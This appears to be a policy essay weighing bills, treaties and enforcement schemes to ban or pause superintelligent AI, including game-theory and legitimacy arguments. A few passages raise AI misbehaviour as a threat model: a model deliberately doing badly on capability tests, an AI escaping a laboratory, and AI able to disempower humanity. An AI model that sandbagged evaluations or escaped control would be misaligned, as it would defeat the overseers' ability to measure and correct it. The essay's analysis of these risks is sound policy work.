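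People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

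This ban goes further than the duty not to deploy, because it covers building a system as well as using it. It is also permanent, so even a developer that could prove its system safe would be committing a crime. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, set conditions for lifting its prohibition. If Bostrom is right about the benefits, such conditions matter, because a ban that continued after researchers had solved alignment would cause avoidable deaths without protecting anyone. Congress could, however, repeal the ban.

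Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce it, but even the new Democratic majorities would normally need Republican votes to pass it.

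### Do current models already count?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also counted any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all tasks. Matching people at many tasks is a far lower standard, and on a literal reading GPT-4 may have met it in 2023. Miotti notes that GPT-4 scored better than about 90% of people on the American bar exam, 88% on the law school admission test and 99% on the verbal part of a university entrance test. Today's models do far more, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the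 day Sanders announced the bill. Current models still do poorly on some long jobs, but a definition that mentions only "a broad range" of tasks doesn't require them to do everything.

The sponsors then tightened the wording. In the version introduced on 23 September, an AI system must *exceed* human performance across *most* domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is better, but it doesn't settle which humans to compare the system with. Suppose testers compare a model with people at 100 kinds of mental work, and get these invented results:

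| Wording | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with the best experts |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" across a broad range (3 September) | Succeeds at 80 of 100: banned | Succeeds at 35 of 100: arguably banned |
| "Exceeds" across most domains (23 September) | Succeeds at 70 of 100: banned | Succeeds at 20 of 100: allowed |

The first wording very probably covers current models. The second covers them if they are compared with a typical adult and most of the domains are things people do at a computer, but probably not if they are compared with the best experts. If current models count, the new department would have to supervise the destruction of products that people use every day, which most people who tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence do not have in mind.

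American courts also refuse to enforce criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. Congress could solve this by specifying a set of tests and the score at which a system would be banned. But companies could then build systems that scored just below the limit, and a model that recognised the tests might do badly on purpose.

The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger much more directly. Even Hubinger and Coxon do not think today's models meet this definition. But nobody can safely test for this ability, so a court would again have to rely on experts' forecasts.

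### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, the non-profit that briefs legislators about extinction risk, drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human minds, so a system that is brilliant at proving theorems but cannot threaten the state would remain legal.

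The word "circumvent" could still cover existing models. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If Mythos could also break into the systems of British intelligence services, a prosecutor could argue that it is already a superintelligence under this definition.

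ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to develop a superintelligent system intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, and a crime to deploy or operate one. The draft also names several "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Work designed to improve an AI system's ability to do any of these on its own would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Automating AI research would be a separate offence.

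An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further fines for each day the breach continued, and a court would normally order the destruction of the model. A developer could not use good intentions or compliance with its own safety policy as a defence, though people who took part unwittingly would have one. The government would have no exemption, because the main prohibitions bind the Crown.

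Because the ban covers precursor skills, the authorities can act before anyone has built a superintelligence, which is the only time a ban can work. But this also extends the ban to a lot of ordinary business. A British company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks would be improving the model's ability to hack, and the company's directors could face the same maximum sentence as someone who built a superintelligence.

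More than 70 members of parliament and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

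### Why one country is not enough

Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British ban would affect a frontier developer, but Google could move the work to California. An American ban would affect far more companies, and the usual objection is that China would then take the lead. In *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, Scribner (2026) names this fear as an obstacle to any slowdown.

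*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates date from late 2025, and a company that catches up with today's frontier has not yet built a superintelligence.

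A national ban could therefore delay superintelligence only briefly, though six months is worth having if alignment research is going well. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti answers the question about China by proposing to combine an American ban with bilateral agreements and to deter everyone else. Sobel wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to start international talks.

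### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban is in the same 2025 paper, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The researchers strongly favour a halt. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint executive council. The two powers would bring in other countries by persuading them of the danger, offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, or threatening sanctions.

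The coalition would first limit the number of calculations that anyone may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

This is a strict limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times as many as the treaty would allow. The pause in the American bill starts at ten times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing models, because the treaty restricts the training of new ones.

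To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

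An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Running at half capacity, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10²² calculations and four years to reach 10²⁴. Under this rule, a small private cluster could therefore break the first limit without anyone noticing, but would need years to break the second.

Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the larger facilities to check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking, so fewer inspectors would need to visit.

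#### Limits on research

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The paper cites an estimate that the number needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after just over four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. It would soon have to inspect people's home computers, which according to the paper might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

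Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, alone cut the number of calculations needed about sevenfold. An entirely different way of building AI might need few chips.

The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The authors say they dislike restricting research and normally consider it a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would make sure permitted training used only approved methods.

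This part of the plan has become less convincing, because it assumes that AI research needs scarce human experts and OpenAI thinks AI might soon do that work itself. A government could then run a secret project staffed mostly by AIs, with few people who might leak it.

#### Enforcement, stages and costs

The coalition would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, states could use other means to disrupt the offending project. The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include a long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the solutions work, and a single development project under worldwide supervision.

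Since no government is ready to sign such a treaty, the authors propose reaching it in stages. States would first build trust and share information, as they have often done in arms control, then add stronger limits as political support grew.

The authors admit that the plan would:

- deprive people of useful AI,
- end the American lead in the technology,
- hurt companies and financial markets,
- risk exposing secrets to inspectors,
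- give governments new powers that they could abuse.

The treaty is also designed to leave existing chips intact, so a state that openly left it could start a dangerous training run quickly. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade or more to react, but would end most of today's uses of AI.

In 2025 the authors thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately. They warned that the halt has to come before anyone trains a system that is dangerous to run or that can largely automate AI research. Once such a system exists, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive. Since AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, a treaty signed now would probably need some of those controls.

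### One laboratory for the whole world

In a proposal for the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, Miotti suggested a different arrangement. A Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have the sole right to do the most dangerous research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people.) Everyone else would be limited to 10²⁴ calculations, as in MIRI's draft. Miotti's requirement that companies show their systems are safe would apply from a lower "danger threshold".

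MAGIC would work on an isolated network in a closed facility, with scientists from all member countries. It would also run an emergency system for halting AI anywhere, and governments would practise using it every few months, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

MAGIC's main advantage over a complete halt is that scientists could keep studying powerful systems, which may be necessary for solving alignment. A single project also carries less risk than several. If five companies each ran an independent 5% risk of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 23%, while the risk from one equally careful project would be 5%. Without rivals, the project would also have less reason to hurry.

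But a 5% risk of killing everyone is just as wrong when an international body takes it. The duty not to deploy would have to bind MAGIC too, including when it used a system internally. Member states might also quarrel over control of MAGIC, because any government that seized the laboratory would have the most powerful AI in the world. MIRI's draft postpones this problem by leaving a joint project to be considered at the end of the halt. In a 2026 article in Persuasion, Miotti called for a plain international prohibition.

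### When does a halt serve a state's own interest?

Critics of any treaty argue that each state would do better by breaking it. They say that if China pauses, the United States can win by racing, and if China races, the United States must race to avoid losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematical model that the New Indian Express described, and shows when this argument is right.

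Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely scores 1. If its rival wins safely, it scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states score −*C*. The model treats a state that pauses as perfectly safe and gives one that races a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state's expected score is

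P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + P(lose) × [*r* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*) × *C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% under the paper's assumption of low technological uncertainty. The table shows one state's scores for three values of *C*.

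| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, its rival pauses | It pauses, its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 12 | 0.50 | −0.78 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right. Racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both states end up worse off than if both had paused. When *C* is 4, each state should do what the other does, so a halt is stable if each trusts the other to keep it. When *C* is 12, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The best strategy changes when *C* is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

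A government can work out its *C* by asking what risk of catastrophe it would take to avoid certain defeat. If *C* is 1.6, it would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe for a 61% chance of victory, and if *C* is 8.9, only about a 10% chance of catastrophe. So the argument that racing is always best applies only to governments that would rather take a 39% chance of catastrophe than accept certain defeat. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, including them, few leaders who understood that risk should want to take it.

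The reassuring result for high values of *C* depends on the assumption that a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, as if it were developing AI slowly and carefully. A state that had really stopped would have no chance. If its chance is set to zero, pausing against a racing rival scores −0.15 × *C* and racing scores 0.425 − 0.15 × *C*, so racing is better however terrible the catastrophe would be. If a joint halt is still worth 0.5 to each state, it is stable only when *C* is above about 2.3 and each can be confident that the other has stopped. A moratorium would therefore require a way for each state to check on its rival, as well as fear of a catastrophe.

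States would have less reason to race if the gap between winning and losing were smaller. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the paper's two thresholds would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that analysts disagree about whether the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent. Some fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles and destroy them in a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. If Fearon is right, a state could lose the race and keep its deterrent, which would give it less reason to race.

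What governments believe about the danger matters as much as the danger itself. Roussel and colleagues point out that since 2023 several governments have held summits on AI safety and set up institutes to study it, which suggests growing concern. But a president who calls an AI takeover a hoax will race as if the catastrophe could not happen. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race could lead China to join one.

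### Could a state cheat in secret?

AI chips are unusually easy to track at the source. Miotti notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that most of the designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

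A secret data centre could be much smaller. At the price in MIRI's draft, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. Running at half capacity, they would reach 10²⁴ calculations in just over two days. In less than eight months they would reach 10²⁶, the level at which the FRONTIER Act treats a model as frontier. With cooling, they would need roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and a government could hide them inside one.

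Chips that companies have already sold are the harder problem. If the world had ten million of them and inspectors accounted for 99.9%, they would still miss 10,000. The MIRI paper rejects plans that track only new chips, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

States have faced similar problems with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, inspectors track uranium and plutonium in countries that have promised not to build bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

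States can secretly break a ban that has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

A treaty that limited both chips and AI research would probably be more successful at limiting chips, which are scarce, physical and countable, like uranium. AI research is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and much of it has peaceful uses.

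An AI treaty would need to catch cheats more reliably than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The nuclear treaty survived North Korea's bomb because one more small arsenal did not end the world, but a single secret superintelligence might. An AI treaty that caught only most cheats could still be useful, because a secret project would have fewer chips and experts and could no longer copy the latest methods from companies racing in the open. That would give everyone else more time to find it.

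### What the United States and China have agreed

Any such treaty depends on the United States and China, which lead AI development and have so far agreed on very little. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

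The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Either government could later deny it or interpret it as it liked.

None of these reported commitments requires either country to limit model training, count chips or admit inspectors. Both countries could build superintelligence and insist that it was under human control. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which states share information before they limit anything. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country, a quick and honest warning could help the other country contain the system and avoid mistaking the escape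 for an attack.

### Sabotage and air strikes

If a state refused to stop, others might try to force it. Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to be willing to enforce an agreement by destroying a rogue data centre in an air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He was not calling for violence by individuals.

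Many readers were shocked by the argument, but part of it is hard to reject. A ban that nobody will enforce restrains only cautious developers, the ones we would most want to build AI if anyone did. MIRI's draft also leaves room for force, since it lets states go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, perhaps starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and ending with the bombing of data centres. A state that foresaw this would not make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

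Both proposals could start the war they are meant to prevent. A state that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to attack because of what it believed was happening inside a building, whereas nuclear deterrence concerns a missile launch, which everyone can recognise. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so each side may judge the balance of power differently. Fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead could also make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

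Suppose spies report a secret project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and an air strike would halve that risk. If the report is true, the strike saves 400 million lives in expectation. If the strike also has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, it also kills 100 million in expectation. On these invented numbers, the strike looks justified. But if there is only a 20% chance that the report is true, the expected benefit falls to 80 million lives, and the strike does more harm than good.

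Such reports have been badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Striking a real target can also backfire. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a 1981 air strike without starting a wider war, but Iraq then enlarged its weapons effort and continued it in secret. A country that lost a data centre to a strike might likewise build the next one underground.

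Yudkowsky's proposal is safer than deterrence by sabotage in one respect, because it assumes an agreement that defines a violation. A suspected state could also let inspectors in to show that it had complied, but this helps only if other governments believe the findings. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 even though inspectors there had found no active weapons programme.

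## Would it be legitimate for states to step in?

A ban on superintelligence is legitimate if governments have the right to impose it. The ban might still fail because some state cheats, but that is a question of feasibility. A law against murder is legitimate even in a town whose police rarely catch murderers, and a dictator has no right to jail critics, however efficiently he does it.

Whether a restriction would work affects whether it is legitimate, because a government should not restrict people for no benefit. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for a free-market American think tank, Thierer (2023) calls bans and pauses "futile" because many nations would never agree to them. If so, a ban would be harder to justify as well as harder to enforce. But this objection applies much more to a worldwide ban than to a state keeping one company's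 model off its domestic market.

### The basic case

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Even on this narrow view of the state, the case for intervention is simple:

1. A state may use force to stop people from exposing others to grave danger without their consent.
2. A developer that deploys a system with a significant risk of killing everyone does this.
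3. Therefore a state may stop the developer.

A developer's expertise does not give it permission to deploy a system that could kill everyone, even if it understands the system better than any official. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that AI companies now exercise a kind of public authority that no public gave them. It cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that fairer internal procedures do not solve this, because a company's authority still doesn't come from the consent of the people it governs. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's published principles for Claude, arguing that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". Both papers are about the rules that govern AI behaviour, but the lack of public consent matters far more when a company is deciding whether to risk everyone's life. Stuart Russell told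 AP that the companies themselves say that if they succeed, "there's a good chance that human life ends" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) points out that companies' lack of a mandate does not show that a government would do better. The paper adds that market forces lead companies to make their products safer, especially when users can see the improvement. This is true of a chatbot that gives bad advice, because customers notice and leave. But customers don't leave over a hidden risk of extinction, and they couldn't respond after an extinction, so companies have too little incentive to prevent one. Most objections to intervention are about governments' own failings.

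### Acting on disputed forecasts

Thierer thinks governments should not make developers prove that a technology is harmless before they use it. He thinks such rules have hidden harms, including lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs, and that they stop people from learning by trial and error. He wants people to be free by default to develop new technology without asking permission first, an approach he calls "permissionless innovation".

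However, Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for a few uses of AI that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. The dispute is therefore about which dangers are serious enough for a state to act before harm occurs. Trial and error is also a poor method when the first serious error could kill everyone.

The law requires different amounts of evidence for different restrictions. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt before someone can be imprisoned for a crime. Officials need much less evidence to quarantine someone. During Ebola outbreaks they have confined people for 21 days for having been near a patient, though most of them never fell ill. Regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, even without any evidence that it is harmful. A company that has to withhold a model is most like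 the drug maker, because it loses money but nobody loses their freedom. Prison sentences for building superintelligence need a stronger justification and, above all, a clear definition of the crime.

American courts have also let legislators act on disputed science. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on Henning Jacobson, a Massachusetts pastor who had refused a compulsory smallpox vaccination. Jacobson wanted to show that vaccination was ineffective and dangerous, as some doctors believed. The court held that the legislature could choose between opposing medical views, though judges could still strike down a measure that went far beyond what public safety required. But everybody knew that smallpox killed people, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. The case therefore offers more support for a delay that officials can lift than for a permanent ban.

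Disagreement among experts does not justify leaving the decision to a company. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and the public should decide how much is acceptable. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes a related argument about the values built into AI. If no theory can settle which values are right, giving everyone affected a say can justify the choice politically.

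The Persuasion article mentioned earlier raises the harder problem that holding back AI might deprive humanity of tools it needs to survive, such as universal vaccines or defences against asteroids. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million for asteroids and comets, and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. If AI would otherwise have removed both dangers immediately, a ten-year delay would add a risk of about one in ten million from asteroids and comets and one in 300 from pandemics, or roughly 0.33 percentage points in total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

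This probably overstates the harm from delay, because AI could also help someone engineer a pandemic, and developers could go on using safer systems to design vaccines. But it shows that a government can't assume delay is harmless.

Because forecasts change, a law based on them should expire unless legislators renew it, perhaps every three years, after independent experts publish a new assessment. But a deadlocked legislature might let the law lapse even if the danger were just as great.

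### Surveillance and authoritarian abuse

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, fears government power over AI more than he fears the companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted in November that frontier models would need approval from a federal department, which would refuse it until companies suppressed opinions it disliked. He thinks this would end in "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

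The MIRI researchers, who support a ban, admit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence and managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is many decades away will see a definite loss of privacy now in exchange for protection against a distant danger.

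The best-known argument for mass surveillance is in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but one might be black, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, for instance, someone among billions of people would do it. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing could then protect civilisation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and computers analysing the recordings for signs of bomb-making. He also warns that such surveillance could help a tyranny to take hold and last.

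States would not yet need to monitor the public to control AI, because nobody can train a frontier model at home. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that limits on computing power would not need "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", since only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. Chips could report how much computing they had done without revealing any data or models, and anyone could be allowed to inspect the reporting software to check that it recorded nothing else.

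But this may not last. If the computing needed for a training run keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate cited earlier, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take one chip in about ten and a half years (3^10.5 is roughly 100,000), and anyone could keep that chip at home. People who worry about surveillance therefore have a reason to want states to act while only a few companies need watching.

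Another danger is that governments would stop companies from using powerful AI and then use it themselves. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants are an important check on a president, because they have their own values and interests. A president who replaced them with AI systems would remove that check. LawAI proposes that major government deployments should need Congress's consent, much as senior appointments need the Senate's.

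A law that blocked private systems but exempted the government's own would be the worst combination, since a military superintelligence could kill everyone just as a commercial one could. The British bill avoids this by binding the Crown. This would make government secrets harder to keep, because outsiders would have to inspect classified projects. To prevent censorship, a law could also list the dangers that justify blocking a model and forbid officials to consider lawful opinions in its output. Officials would then be slower to deal with unforeseen dangers.

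### Regulatory capture

A regulator is "captured" if it serves the industry it is supposed to control. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks makes the same charge against the plan Amodei published in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but firms making small custom models cannot.

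If complying with the rules cost $50 million a year, it would take up half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million a year, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August.

Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies and less capable models. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn adds that regulation rarely wipes out competition, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model. But the cost of computing power already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier AI, and an audit adds little to that cost. An exemption should depend on what a model can do, not on the company's revenue, to avoid the gap in the July text of the FRONTIER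 Act.

The motives of companies that support regulation are hard to judge. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI now want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want companies to have to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. These limits would restrict OpenAI, which counts against Sacks's suspicion, but they would also stop rivals from overtaking it. Legislators can avoid guessing at motives by considering whether a rule would be worth having if nobody in the industry had proposed it.

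Capture could also make a regulator too lenient, which is worse when the danger is extinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A careless approval can be more dangerous than no regulator, because people assume somebody has checked. The blogger thezvi worries that companies could produce risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses.

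The remedy is independent experts. The regulator, not the developer, should choose them and pay them from a levy on the industry, and they should own no shares in the companies they assess. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for these companies or hold their shares, so this rule would slow approvals and could create the "long queues" that Sacks predicts. More outsiders would also see trade secrets.

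Sacks prefers product liability to approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability is less open to capture because courts apply it after the harm, but that also means it can't deal with extinction. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and thinks neither is enough alone.

### Orders without reasons

The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how badly officials can use a power to stop AI. The company got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would halt nearly all their new releases. Anthropic had money at stake, but because the government published no reasons, nobody could check whether the objection was right.

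In the government's defence, an emergency can require action before a hearing is possible. A fire officer, for example, may clear a building before writing a report. But the law sets out who may give such an order and when, and the owner can challenge it afterwards. The June order was wrong because it had no such legal basis and could not be challenged afterwards, not because it was fast.

Perez argues that a law on stopping AI has to settle who may order a halt, what evidence justifies it, whose knowledge counts when someone reviews it, and who is responsible if it comes too late or was a mistake. An emergency power that met these conditions might work as follows:

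1. A statute names the official who can order a halt and the dangers that justify one.
2. The order takes effect immediately. Within three days, the official gives the company full reasons and publishes a summary.
3. Within two weeks, a judge hears both sides and independent experts, then confirms or cancels the order.
4. A confirmed order expires after a fixed time unless the judge renews it. The model then returns to the ordinary approval process, not straight to the market.

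This procedure causes little delay because the halt comes first. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would instead require the government to win in court before it could stop anything. Before the midterm elections, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. It is unclear whether a block would take effect before or after the court ruled.

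Publishing reasons risks revealing more secrets. If the government had described in June exactly how to get around Anthropic's safeguards, it would have taught attackers the method before the company could block it. A closed hearing solves this, but judges who hear only one side are a weak check on the government. From 1979 to 2012, the secret American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 government requests, though it required changes to some others before approving them. Lawyers with security clearance would therefore need to argue the company's case.

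### People who have no vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but if the US government allows a dangerous deployment, everyone else faces the same risk of death without having had a vote. People abroad may also lose a useful product if it blocks one. After the June order cut off foreign users, the British government began to examine how losing frontier models would affect the country's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. One fear was that British companies would be more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

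Foreigners have a much stronger claim not to be killed by another country's companies than to be supplied by them, so a state needs less agreement from abroad to stop a deployment than to permit one. Foreigners can still have a serious complaint when a government blocks a model, since a patient in Lagos may die waiting for a cure that an American regulator has delayed.

This defence does not cover states that force other countries to stop, as the United States and China could under the MIRI treaty. The researchers justify starting with a council of two on the grounds that these countries have power over AI and that having few parties allows flexibility. But the two have only about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese cannot vote their government out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar complaint because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to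 all other signatories. India has always refused to sign it and calls it discriminatory.

One solution is to let a small council order a halt but require a much larger and more representative assembly to approve any deployment of superintelligence. The council could still halt deployment quickly, but the assembly would be slow to approve it, which could delay cures for diseases. Giving more governments access to the safety evidence would also make leaks more likely.

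### Resilience as an alternative

States can also prepare society to withstand dangerous AI instead of forbidding it. They can develop vaccines faster, screen orders for dangerous DNA, clean the air in buildings and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. None of these measures requires imprisoning people for training a model. Thierer similarly favours "soft law" (informal standards and agreements) and constant communication between governments and developers over a global regulator.

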